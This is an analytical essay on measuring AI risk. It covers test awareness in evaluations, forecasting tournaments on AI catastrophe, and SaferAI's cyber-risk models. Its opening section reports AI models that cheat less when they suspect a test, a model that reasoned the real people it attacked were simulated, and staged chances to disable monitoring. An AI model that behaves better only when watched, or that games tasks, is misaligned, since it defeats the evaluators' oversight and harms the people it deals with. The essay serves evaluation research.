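If a model behaves better when it thinks someone is testing it, tests will underestimate how often it misbehaves, and running more test queries won't fix the error. In a hypothetical case, a model misbehaves once in 1,000 replies normally and once in 100,000 when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in 96% of test queries and 5% of real ones, the test shows about one bad reply in 20,000, while users get about one in 1,050. The test understates the real rate by a factor of about 19.

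The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 and found that in 96% of cases the model considered whether it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) treats this as part of a wider weakening of the properties that let people oversee AI systems. A model may consider this possibility without believing it, and even if it does believe it, it may act no differently. Anthropic's own measure is stricter, counting only cases where signs of test awareness inside the model connect to a choice it made. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts met that standard, up from 36% or less for three earlier models. The post criticises Anthropic for barely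 estimating the size, or even the direction, of the effect on behaviour. Both estimates are needed to correct the measured rate of misbehaviour.

A small experiment suggests that telling a model it is being tested can greatly reduce its cheating. For *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), the researcher added one line to a task, saying that it belonged to a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while its predecessor's fell only from 57% to 53%. The researcher describes the work, which took a couple of days, as tentative. It covers one task, on which the models were known to cheat, and one added line, chosen as the most "telling" change from an earlier experiment. If the gap holds more widely, a test that Fable 5.2 recognized as one could understate its cheating rate nearly fivefold.

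A model's suspicion that it is being tested can also make it behave worse. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the AISI incident of July 2026. In the recreation, the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the real people it was attacking were simulated. Correcting for test awareness may therefore raise the estimated rates of some misbehaviours and lower those of others.

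Using real conversations avoids much of the problem of models recognizing tests. In Williams and colleagues' study, GPT-5.2 was asked whether transcripts came from tests. It classified at least 98.9% of transcripts from each group of conventional tests as tests, based on exam-style questions and similar cues, but only 5.1% of simulated conversations and 5.4% of real ones. Real conversations work best for measuring everyday misbehaviour, because they seldom give a model a chance to disable its monitoring or copy itself elsewhere. Researchers have to stage such opportunities to measure a model's tendency to take them, and these staged scenarios are the ones it is most likely to identify as tests.

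### From a bad output to a catastrophe

At the observed rate, a billion GPT-5.4 replies would include about 3.2 million fabricated facts, and almost none of them would contribute to a disaster. To estimate the risk of an epidemic from a rate of harmful answers, a modeller also has to estimate how many people would act on an answer and succeed. For an agent, the modeller needs the probability of escalation, and the contained incidents of 2026 are weak evidence about it.

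An average rate also doesn't show whether failures happen together. Jones and colleagues' formula for total risk treats each answer as an independent draw, which is reasonable for unrelated users asking about chemicals. But copies of one model share the same flaws, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face also shared messages. A failure that affects one in a million replies at random is a very different hazard from one that affects every copy on the same afternoon, even if both have the same average rate over a year.

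Anthropic describes catastrophic risk in words. One of the eight main claims in its *Risk Report* (2026) is that it is "very unlikely" that severe misalignment pervades a model's behaviour without anyone knowing. The report lists as a limitation that models may be aware of being tested more often than the company believes. A few weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment "low" instead of "very low", because the recent incidents had made the company less certain. A count of bad replies per 100,000 can't confirm or refute either description unless someone also states how often such behaviour would end in catastrophe.

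## Forecasters' short-run accuracy and their long-run estimates of AI catastrophe

Counts of bad replies or contained incidents can't give the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100, so someone has to estimate it using judgment. If that person has also forecast events whose outcomes are now known, their accuracy on those forecasts might indicate how far to trust the estimate. The Forecasting Research Institute collected both kinds of forecast from the same people in its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament.

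### An eightfold disagreement about extinction

The tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other threats. Participants made forecasts and refined them in teams over four stages, with prizes available for explaining their reasoning well. The table shows the medians reported by Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute. A catastrophe means more than 10% of humanity dies within five years, and extinction includes any fall in population below 5,000.

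| Median forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI catastrophe, AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI extinction, superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI extinction, AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion hardly changed either side's views. They suspect that people look for evidence that confirms what they already believe when no result will soon embarrass them.

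A survey after the tournament asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour, would arrive by 2070. Under that assumption, the median estimate of the risk of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1% among the superforecasters who answered, and from 2% to 6% among the experts. The experts' median was about nine times the superforecasters' before the assumption and six times afterwards, so most of the disagreement was about what such AI would do rather than when it would arrive.

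### What the resolved questions showed

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Four of the outcomes were AI results that came sooner or went further than most participants expected. The institute's summary of the scoring, *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

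| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (questions on many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more than the experts. Treating the four results as independent and multiplying their ratios favours the experts by about 65 to 1. But anyone who expected slow progress in language models would have been wrong about all four, and if all four count as a single surprise, the averages favour the experts by only 2.5 to 1.

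The experts did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, when the median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million. The climate experts were different people from the AI experts, but both results would be explained if specialists tend to expect fast progress in their own field, and that tendency would have helped the AI experts by luck.

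Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. Individual participants did not beat two simple algorithms, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate, but it still did not beat the trend algorithm. Many of the questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't occur, which such algorithms predict well. A catastrophe without precedent has no trend to extend, and the no-change algorithm would give it a probability of zero.

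The institute then checked whether more accurate participants held different views about the long run. The correlations between accuracy and estimates of the various risks by 2100 were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. With 169 people, a correlation stronger than about 0.15 would normally have been significant, so the scores rule out a close link between measured accuracy and concern about AI. A link with underlying skill is still possible, because 38 questions measure skill only roughly and the participants were too alike in accuracy for a modest relationship to show up well. In the later study of the wet-lab trial, the participants who predicted best gave lower risk estimates than their colleagues, but their accuracy was judged on a single experiment.

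The essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that governments shouldn't use such forecasts at all. The tournament supports the premise that the forecasts are unreliable, since it gives no good reason to prefer either 0.38% or 3% over the other. But whether a government can use them depends on the decision it faces. When the institute asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000 or 100 new researchers among the threats, both groups gave AI the largest share. A government deciding where to spend a little more could act on that agreement, but it wouldn't help a government decide whether the risk exceeds a threshold of 1%, because the two estimates fall on either side of it.

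### Why scores barely register rare events

The Brier score is a common measure of accuracy on yes-or-no questions. It is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't:

Brier score = (forecast − outcome)²

Someone who gives rain a 70% chance scores 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it stays dry. Lower scores are better. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

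Suppose one forecaster gives a catastrophe a 0.1% chance and another gives it 1%. If it doesn't happen, their scores are 0.000001 and 0.0001. The estimates differ by a factor of ten, but the scores differ by only about 0.0001. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reports scores of 0.101 for the best AI model of October 2025 and 0.081 for superforecasters, a gap 200 times as large.

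If the catastrophe happens, the scores are 0.998 and 0.980, a gap of about 0.018. One event therefore outweighs about 180 non-events. If the two people forecast 100 independent dangers, each with a true 1% chance, there is a 37% chance that none of them occurs. In that case, the forecaster whose figures were ten times too low gets the better score.

A different formula wouldn't help much, for the same reason that years without an epidemic do little to show which of two estimates of epidemic risk is better. The tournament's forecasts for 2030 will have the same problem. Superforecasters gave a 99.99% chance that no AI catastrophe would occur by then, and AI experts gave 99.65%. If none occurs, the result will favour the superforecasters by a ratio of only 1.003 to 1.

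### AI systems catch up with the superforecasters

Karger, Bastani and colleagues built ForecastBench to test AI systems on a standard set of forecasting questions. Half the questions come from data series such as share prices, and half from prediction markets and similar platforms. AI likely reached parity with superforecasters on it in July 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that the leading system, from the company Cassi AI, also ranked above the superforecasters on the market questions, which depend more on judgment about one-off events.

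Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters in the comparison gave their answers back in July 2024, largely alone and with little chance to update, although they normally work in teams. Good Judgment sells superforecasting and so has a stake in the comparison, but the institute also lists the age of their forecasts as a limitation. The market questions have a further problem, because forecasters could see a market price before they answered. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, tested 527 sets of forecasts against the market price and found that 442 did significantly worse. None clearly beat it after a correction for the number of tests.

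A contest with new human forecasts produced a similar result to the institute's. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares ten professional forecasters at Metaculus, a forecasting platform, with a team of the ten best bots. The professionals' lead shrank from 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 to 0.26 in the summer of 2026, a gap well within chance. The evidence that bots match professionals on questions that resolve soon therefore looks solid. The institute has since started asking AI models for the probability of catastrophe too, but the models, like people, lack feedback on those forecasts.

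Skill can also fail to carry over between questions that look alike. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, describes an institute's test from about a year earlier in which AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as what would follow if a party won an election, than on ordinary ones. Estimates of how much a safeguard would reduce a risk are also conditional. Forecasters are also weak at predicting AI progress. Alexander recounts that in the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, that year, but AI had solved one by November.

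### Earlier dates without higher risk estimates

Forecasters have raised their expectations of AI. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, a panel of experts and superforecasters rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale, on which electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. Between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which roughly halved the gap between the two groups.

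In the 2026 survey, the median expert and the median superforecaster each gave an 80% chance that AGI would exist before 2100. Assuming it would, the experts' median date for its arrival was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047. AGI here meant affordable AI that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation.

Some of the panel's short-run forecasts were soon out of date. The panel expected that by the end of 2026 the best AI would complete software tasks of about three and a half hours with 80% success, up from an hour and a half when the survey opened. A model reached three hours and six minutes before the survey closed. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored many public forecasts and found that superforecasters had underestimated progress the most and experts by less, while mainly AI company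 leaders had overestimated it, and only slightly. Forecasters who already expected rapid change have also shortened their timelines. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers in 2027. In August, the most bullish of them had given it an even chance of arriving before 2029.

Estimates of catastrophe have not clearly risen along with these. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that the institute's expert panel put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 5% in mid-2026, whereas the tournament's AI experts had put it at 12% in 2022. The later panel also includes economists and policy researchers, so the drop may reflect who answered. If so, changing the panel can more than halve the estimate, which matters as much as most of the evidence that arrived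 between the two surveys.

### Checks that need no outcome

A consistency test checks whether someone's probabilities obey the rules of probability, and it can be run now, without waiting until 2100 to see what happens. The probability of a catastrophe cannot fall as the deadline moves later, extinction cannot be more likely than a catastrophe that includes it, and the total risk cannot be smaller than the risk from any one cause.

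Consistency matters for accuracy because inconsistent forecasts score worse than they need to, whatever happens. Suppose someone gives each of two candidates a 60% chance of winning when one of them must win. Whoever wins, the two Brier scores, where lower is better, add up to 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52, and changing both forecasts to 50% would reduce the total to 0.50. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that every inconsistent set of probabilities can be improved in this way. But a consistent forecaster can still be far from the truth. Both groups' medians in the tournament rise with later deadlines and are lower for extinction than for catastrophe, as consistency requires, yet they differ by a factor of eight.

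Another rule links the extinction estimates to the dates for AGI:

P(extinction) ≥ P(AGI by 2070) × P(extinction if AGI by 2070)

The superforecasters' 0.225% estimate of extinction and their 1% estimate given AGI are consistent only if the chance of AGI by 2070 is at most 22.5%. The 2026 superforecasters gave an 80% chance of AGI this century and a 50% chance that, if it came, it would arrive by 2047. Together, these imply a 40% chance of AGI by 2047. Someone who accepted that figure and kept the 1% would have to raise their extinction estimate to at least 0.4%. The comparison is rough, because the newer definition of AGI is easier to meet and a group's median estimates can be inconsistent even when each forecaster's own estimates are consistent.

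By the same rule, a superforecaster who became certain of AGI by 2070 would raise their estimate of the risk to only 1%, while the experts said 6% on the same assumption. Correcting every mistake about the speed of AI progress would therefore leave a sixfold difference between the two groups.

### Predicting other people's answers

Reciprocal scoring rewards people for predicting the answer of another skilled group. If that group is trying to answer accurately, a careful estimate of the truth should be a good prediction of its answer. The tournament used this method for all questions about years after 2030. Participants gave their own forecasts and were scored on how closely they predicted those of the superforecasters and the experts.

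Hadshar notes some evidence that people who are good at predicting others' forecasts also forecast more accurately over short periods, but adds that nobody has established the link for long periods. In the tournament, participants who predicted others' forecasts well were less worried about AI. The top fifth of superforecasters on this measure put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.088%, and the top fifth of experts put it at 0.24%, a twelfth of the median for all the AI experts. Karger and colleagues found that participants who were very worried about AI overestimated how worried others were.

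These results are weak grounds for cutting the estimate. The top fifth of experts was five people. The superforecasters outscored the experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, a fairly small community whose members often discuss forecasts. If reciprocal scores identified the people with the best judgment about risk, one might also expect those who did best on the resolved questions to be less worried, but they weren't.

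The Olympiad result shows that a forecaster can pass both checks and still be wrong. AI reached the gold standard in July 2025. A participant who in 2022 gave AI a 2% chance of gold by mid-2025, and a higher chance by each later year, would have been consistent and would have predicted the superforecasters' answer almost exactly.

A more direct approach is to look for early events on which the two camps disagree. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, 22 people searched together for questions resolving by 2030 that would most change their minds. The worried participants put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. If a person's forecasts are consistent, their estimate today equals the average of the estimates they expect to hold later. A sceptic whom some event would move from 0.12% to 5% can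 therefore give that event at most a 2.4% chance. Useful questions are therefore ones that sceptics are almost certain will resolve their way and worried forecasters are not. Such questions may be scarce, since the tournament's strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run.

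## SaferAI's cyber risk models and the sensitivity of their results

The tournament's forecasters each gave one probability for a whole catastrophe. Researchers at SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, ask experts about the parts of a harm and calculate the total from their answers. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, December 2025) describes nine of their models of AI-assisted cyberattacks. Cyberattacks happen every day, but attackers rarely publish their failures and victims often don't report attacks, so most of the numbers in these models come from judgment.

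### From a test score to annual damage

All nine models multiply the same four factors:

annual damage = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × probability that every step succeeds × damage per success

The steps come from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts intruders' actions by 14 objectives, such as getting into a network or moving between its machines. The team first estimated the baseline value of each factor, mostly from data two or three years old, and a cybersecurity expert reviewed each baseline model. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) describe a small test of such reviews in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*. They sent one reviewer 12 probabilities, three of which they had falsified along with the supporting reasons, and he objected to all three. This shows that he read the figures critically, but a reviewer who catches only 37% of false figures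 would still catch all three about 5% of the time.

To estimate uplift, the team asked experts to translate scores on two tests of AI hacking ability into changes in each factor. Cybench has 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws. Typically, experts are given the hardest task that an AI system can solve and estimate how likely attackers with full access to that system would be to complete a given step. Each expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies between those two. A Monte Carlo simulation then draws a random value for every factor from the experts' ranges, multiplies the values together, and repeats this many times. The spread of the results represents the experts' uncertainty.

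Human experts made the estimates for only one of the nine scenarios, in which moderately capable attackers break into a small business through its public-facing software, steal and encrypt its data, and demand a ransom. Nine of the 43 experts the team approached took part. Each had to give 50 best guesses, with ranges and reasons, and then revise them after group discussion. The exercise took eight weeks and cost about $10,000. For the other eight scenarios, the team had the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer in the roles of five security specialists, and one human expert looked through its answers for implausible values.

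### What the experts' answers implied

For the ransomware scenario, the team compared attackers with no AI, with the best AI of late 2025, and with a hypothetical system that could solve every task in the Cybench and BountyBench tests. The estimated damage and its uncertainty both rose at each level. The estimated damage rose faster with BountyBench scores than with Cybench scores, perhaps because BountyBench resembles real attacks more closely or because the five tasks chosen from it covered a wider range of difficulty.

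Without AI, gaining higher privileges on a network stopped attackers more often than moving between machines did, but with late-2025 AI the order reversed. The simulated harm totals were so skewed that more than three quarters of them fell below the mean, so reporting only the mean would give a very different impression from reporting only the median.

Some of the experts' answers look like mistakes. One expert gave a value for attackers with AI that was three times lower than the baseline without it, and another gave the same value for all five levels of AI ability. Murray and colleagues also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their estimates were far from the group's average, as people aware of their own uncertainty should. The correlation ranged from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another. The simulation uses every expert's ranges without adjustment, so an overconfident expert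 makes the total look more certain than it should.

The team then ran the same ransomware model with Claude's answers in place of the humans'. Claude's probabilities for individual steps were on average within 6% of the human experts'. This close agreement is little reason to trust the total, because the human answers implied an increase in total damage that was in some cases more than ten times as large as Claude's. Claude and the experts disagreed mainly about quantities, such as the number of attackers and the size of the damage, for which Claude's figures were up to 70% lower. If attackers, attempts and damage were all 70% lower, the total would be 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7%, of the human figure.

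### Varying one input, then all of them

Replacing the experts is an informal sensitivity analysis. For a more systematic one, take an invented example in which 200 attackers make 10 attempts a year each. An attack has three steps, each with a 50% chance of success, and a successful attack does $0.4 million of damage:

200 × 10 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × $0.4 million = $100 million a year

Suppose the true probability of each step could be as low as 0.3 or as high as 0.7.

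| Change | Annual damage at 0.3 | Annual damage at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| One step changes | $60 million | $140 million |
| All three steps change together | $22 million | $274 million |

Changing one input at a time takes little work and helps a modeller decide which input to research first. Here, it gives a high estimate 2.3 times the low one. Changing all three steps together gives a high estimate nearly 13 times the low one. A modeller who reported only the first range would be assuming, perhaps without noticing, that at most one input is wrong.

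The wider range deserves more weight if errors in the inputs are correlated. Suppose the probability of each of the three steps is equally likely to be 0.3 or 0.7. If these probabilities are independent, the chance that all are high and damage exceeds $200 million is one in eight. If they all depend on one unknown, such as how good AI systems are at hacking, that chance is one in two. Average damage is $100 million when they are independent and $148 million when they move together, because the high case raises the average more than the low case reduces it. Assuming independence therefore lowers the average by about a third, even though the experts' answers about each step are the same in both cases.

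SaferAI's method reduces this problem in three ways. The experts estimate each step on the assumption that the attacker has completed the one before. They also tie their answers to a test score, which accounts for some of what the steps have in common. And each run of the simulation takes all its values from a single expert. If one expert answered 0.3 for every step and another answered 0.7, using one expert per run would keep the average at $148 million, while mixing their answers would lower it to $100 million.

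The simulation still treats errors within one expert's answers as unrelated, though. An expert who has overrated AI's help with one step has probably overrated it for the next, but the simulation draws the two values separately. Krys, a co-author of the models, calls the independence of the inputs a limiting assumption. He says the team has not modelled the links between inputs because experts would have to estimate those too, and bad estimates could do more harm than leaving the links out.

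Murray and colleagues also measured how much learning the true value of one factor would shift the whole distribution of totals. In each of the nine models, the four factors contributed about equally, so better data on any one of them, such as the number of attackers, would leave most of the uncertainty in place.

### Changing the structure

Sensitivity analysis can also test the choices a modeller makes before anyone estimates a number. Suppose attackers have two techniques for one of the three steps in the example, and each technique works half the time. If an attacker needs both to work, the step succeeds 25% of the time and the annual damage is $50 million. If the attacker has time to try only one, the step succeeds 50% of the time and the damage is $100 million. If the attacker can try both and needs only one to work, the step succeeds 75% of the time and the damage is $150 million.

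SaferAI's modellers choose among these three rules whenever they split a step into techniques. In the example, the total varies more with the choice of rule than it does when the step's probability changes from 0.3 to 0.7. A Monte Carlo simulation would not show this because it varies the numbers but keeps the rule fixed, so the ranges it produces leave out model error.

All nine models make two larger structural assumptions, that defenders do not improve their defences as attackers get better AI and that attackers can use that AI as if it had no safeguards. Both assumptions raise the estimates. Murray and colleagues justify them by arguing that attackers probably adopt AI faster than defenders do, and that determined users could still get around most safeguards in 2025.

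Other choices push the estimates down. The team chose nine of the 560 combinations that its categories of attacker, target and method allow. None of the nine involves a worm, a program that spreads by itself between machines. GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* models that threat separately, based on the WannaCry and NotPetya worms. Even within the nine scenarios, rare attacks with enormous damage could make up much of the expected harm, but the experts estimated averages. The team doubts that people can judge such extremes by intuition. Someone deciding whether to release an AI system would want to know its effect on all cybercrime, but the team says estimating that would take many more models.

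### Dividing an increase among its causes

When AI changes several factors at once, a defender may want to know how much of the extra damage each one caused, but the answer depends on the order in which the changes are counted. In the invented example, suppose AI raises the number of attackers from 200 to 300 and the chance of success at one step from 0.5 to 0.7. Annual damage rises from $100 million to $210 million. If the increase in attackers is counted first, it adds $50 million and the higher chance of success adds $60 million. In the opposite order, the higher chance of success adds $40 million and the increase in attackers adds $70 million.

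Neither order is more correct. Shapley attribution, a method from game theory, averages over all possible orders. It assigns $60 million of the increase to the extra attackers and $50 million to the easier step. The shares always add up to the total change, and two factors that contribute equally get equal shares.

SaferAI's models multiply their factors, so the team applied the method to the logarithm of the damage, where multiplication becomes addition and the order no longer matters. Each factor's share is then proportional to the logarithm of its increase. In the example, the attackers' share is log 1.5 / log 2.1, or about 55%. Across the nine models, no factor was consistently the main cause of the increase, and the number of attempts per attacker was never the main cause. In the scenario that human experts estimated, late-2025 AI raised the chance of a successful attack mainly by helping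 attackers gain higher privileges. With the hypothetical stronger system, the steps contributed more evenly.

Shapley attribution divides up whatever change a model produces, including a change that comes from a quirk in the inputs. In two of the nine models, ransomware against large companies and espionage by states, the best AI of late 2025 appeared to reduce the damage. One reason was that Claude expected AI tools to get in the way of such skilled attackers. The other was that it gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than those in the baseline. For quantities such as damage, the team computes the mean of a range like this:

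mean = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

Suppose the baseline damage per attack is most likely $0.4 million but could range from $0.1 million to $5 million, which gives a mean of about $1.1 million. If Claude keeps the same most likely value for attackers with AI but gives a narrower range of $0.2 million to $0.6 million, the mean drops by 64% to $0.4 million. Shapley attribution would assign the whole drop to damage per attack, and a reader could easily conclude that AI makes attacks less harmful.

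Jackson and colleagues suggest checking whether the factors keep the same order of importance when the inputs come from different experts, which would catch some of these quirks. An order that changes from one panel to another is a poor basis for setting priorities, and even a stable order shows only that the model is coherent.

### Checking the language model's estimates

Eight of the nine risk models depend on Claude's estimates, most of which can't be checked against recorded values. Researchers have therefore tested whether language models behave as a competent expert would. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) ran such tests mainly on two other language models, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1. Fritz also co-authored SaferAI's report, so the two studies are not fully independent.

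An estimator should not give a lower estimate of uplift when the AI system is more capable. SaferAI's prompts said that the system could solve the named task and all easier ones, so a harder task implied a more capable system. For some factors, Claude Sonnet 4.5 still gave lower estimates for harder tasks, although the team concedes that it may have ranked the tasks incorrectly. Lorenz and Fritz repeated an earlier SaferAI pilot about criminals writing malware, and both of their models gave higher probabilities as the tasks got harder. Passing this test shows that an estimator can put levels of ability in order, but not that its probabilities are the right size, because 1%, 2% and 3% would pass just as well as 10%, 20% and 30%.

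Better evidence should also improve the estimates. Lorenz and Fritz used language models to predict how well an AI system had scored on a hacking test, given the scores of other systems. The correlation between predicted and actual scores on Cybench was −0.22 with all the names hidden and 0.97 with the names and descriptions restored. Almost all the improvement came from the names of the AI systems, and a description of the test alone hardly helped. The language models evidently contain a good deal of information about which AI systems are strong, but this is not evidence that they contain information about how criminals would use those systems.

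The same experiment also compared the estimates with true values, which makes it the most informative of these checks. On three hacking tests, the two main models had average errors of between 4.5 and 6.1 percentage points, while guessing the average score of the other systems gave errors of 12 to 20 points. But the prompt contained the scores of similar systems on the same test, and no such list exists for ransomware groups. SaferAI's simulation also needs good ranges as well as good best guesses, and the ranges were less reliable. They contained the true score in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the test.

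Comparison with human experts is harder to interpret because the experts disagree. In the malware pilot, the estimates of two expert groups differed by 16.6 percentage points on average. GPT-5.1 came within an average of 5 points of the group with the higher estimates, while SaferAI had found that its own estimator resembled the more cautious experts. Having two groups so far apart makes it easier for an estimator to match one of them, but it then disagrees with the other.

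Lorenz and Fritz's most useful finding came from reading the models' reasoning. When they repeated the ransomware study, both of their models estimated a ransom below the baseline without AI. The briefing said that 30% of victims pay and that those who pay give $550,000. The question was about the amount paid, but four of the five simulated experts on each panel started from the product of the two figures, $165,000. After the researchers reworded the question, GPT-5.1's answers came within 6% of the human median at every level of AI ability. Because the risk model multiplies damage by all the other factors, this misreading alone could have cut a total by 70%, and nobody would have found the cause from the total alone.

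Jackson and colleagues, several of whom work at SaferAI, conclude that SaferAI's estimator gives coherent answers that change in plausible directions, but that nobody has yet shown the answers to be accurate in absolute terms. Adding more language models to the panel would help less than it seems if the models share biases.

### Asking for the total directly

After SaferAI presented its models on the forum LessWrong, a critic questioned whether it should break the risk down at all. The critic guessed that experts would do better if SaferAI showed them an AI system, described what it could do, and asked how much annual damage they expected. The critic argued that scores on two tests leave out much of what experts could learn about a new system. The critic also argued that modelling contributes much more to estimating risk at a nuclear plant than to estimating risk from cybercrime, where multiplying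 attackers by attempts and probabilities adds little to what experts already know.

The critic mainly objected that the multiplication omits considerations that could change the answer completely. If attacks become very profitable, many more people will attempt them. If businesses lose too much money, they will improve their defences, and governments may step in. Defenders can also use AI to find flaws in their own software before criminals do. Language models might make new kinds of attack possible. An expert who estimates the total can take all of this into account, at least roughly.

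In the invented example, if AI raises the probability of success at all three steps to 0.7, the model gives damage of $274 million a year. If the profits then attract twice as many attackers, the damage rises to $549 million. If defenders instead bring one step back down to 0.3, it falls to $118 million. Two experts who agree on every number in the model could still differ by a factor of nearly five in the damage they expect, because they disagree about which response will follow.

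Krys replied that experts find narrow questions easier to think about and that groups agree on them more readily. He cited studies from the 1980s and 1990s in which detailed questions produced better estimates than broad ones, but granted that they might not apply to this kind of modelling. The critic thought agreement was a bad reason to prefer narrow questions, arguing that experts who agree on the parts but not on the total must disagree about how the parts fit together, and that this disagreement would not show up in a model built by the organisers. Krys answered that experts asked for a total may be imagining different attacks, which narrow questions help to rule out. He accepted that averaging over different imagined attacks might be an advantage and that SaferAI had not tested this.

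Krys also agreed that the models' biggest drawback was probably that they treat attack and defence as static, but he was not confident that experts asked for a total would account for changes any better. He defended the detailed approach mainly because, unlike a single total from each expert, it shows where the risk comes from, which helps people choose safeguards and design tests.

Murray and colleagues had already conceded part of the critic's case in SaferAI's methodology paper. They write that experts answering a broad question can draw on what they know about outcomes without listing every route to them, while a detailed model will inevitably miss some routes. If experts picture different mechanisms when they answer narrow questions, the combined result may not describe any attack that could happen.

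Long chains of steps may also push estimates down, because people may forget to assume that the earlier steps have succeeded. The survey in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* put this objection, known as the multi-stage fallacy, to its forecasters. Suppose half of all attackers complete the first step, and those who do are skilled enough to have a 90% chance at each of the other two. The attack then succeeds 40.5% of the time, and the damage comes to $324 million a year. An expert who answers 50% for every step, forgetting that the weaker attackers have already dropped out, would estimate $100 million. SaferAI tells experts to assume success at the previous step, but they may not manage to do so. In the wet-lab trial, too, multiplying the success rates of separate tasks gave far too low a figure for the whole project.

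Neither side offered a direct comparison of the two methods on attacks like these. Krys said that SaferAI would like to use both and adjust the detailed models using the experts' totals, but that it had lacked the time to do this and the money to pay experts. Such an adjustment might improve the models, but their agreement with the totals would then no longer be evidence that either is right. In a fairer test, separate groups of experts would each use one of the methods to estimate losses that investigators have measured but the experts have not seen.

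Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers to make decisions until the findings are further validated. SaferAI had not yet compared the models with records of real incidents. The team thinks the estimates can help people set priorities, but a model that only multiplies gives limited help with this. In the invented example, a 40% cut to any one of the number of attackers, the success rate of a step, or the damage per attack reduces the total damage to $60 million. The best measure is therefore the one that achieves the largest cut, and defenders need evidence from outside the model to learn how large a cut each measure achieves against attackers who adapt.

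## Cyber risk models compared with recorded AI misuse

SaferAI has proposed testing its method by comparing predicted damage with yearly losses. Murray and colleagues write that if a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and yearly losses show no effect, someone can easily review the model. They see this as an advantage of numbers over words, because a prediction that damage will rise "significantly" is much harder to refute. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published such a comparison, and Jackson and colleagues still describe AI risk modelling as lacking retrospective validation.

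The test is limited because SaferAI's figures assume that every attacker in a scenario makes full use of AI. If AI made attackers ten times as destructive but only 5% of them had adopted it, total damage would rise by only 45%. If losses barely change, the model could be wrong, or few attackers may be using AI yet. SaferAI also calls its results illustrative and warns against reading them as forecasts. The public record can still show which of the models' assumptions look doubtful.

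### Reported attacks and recorded losses

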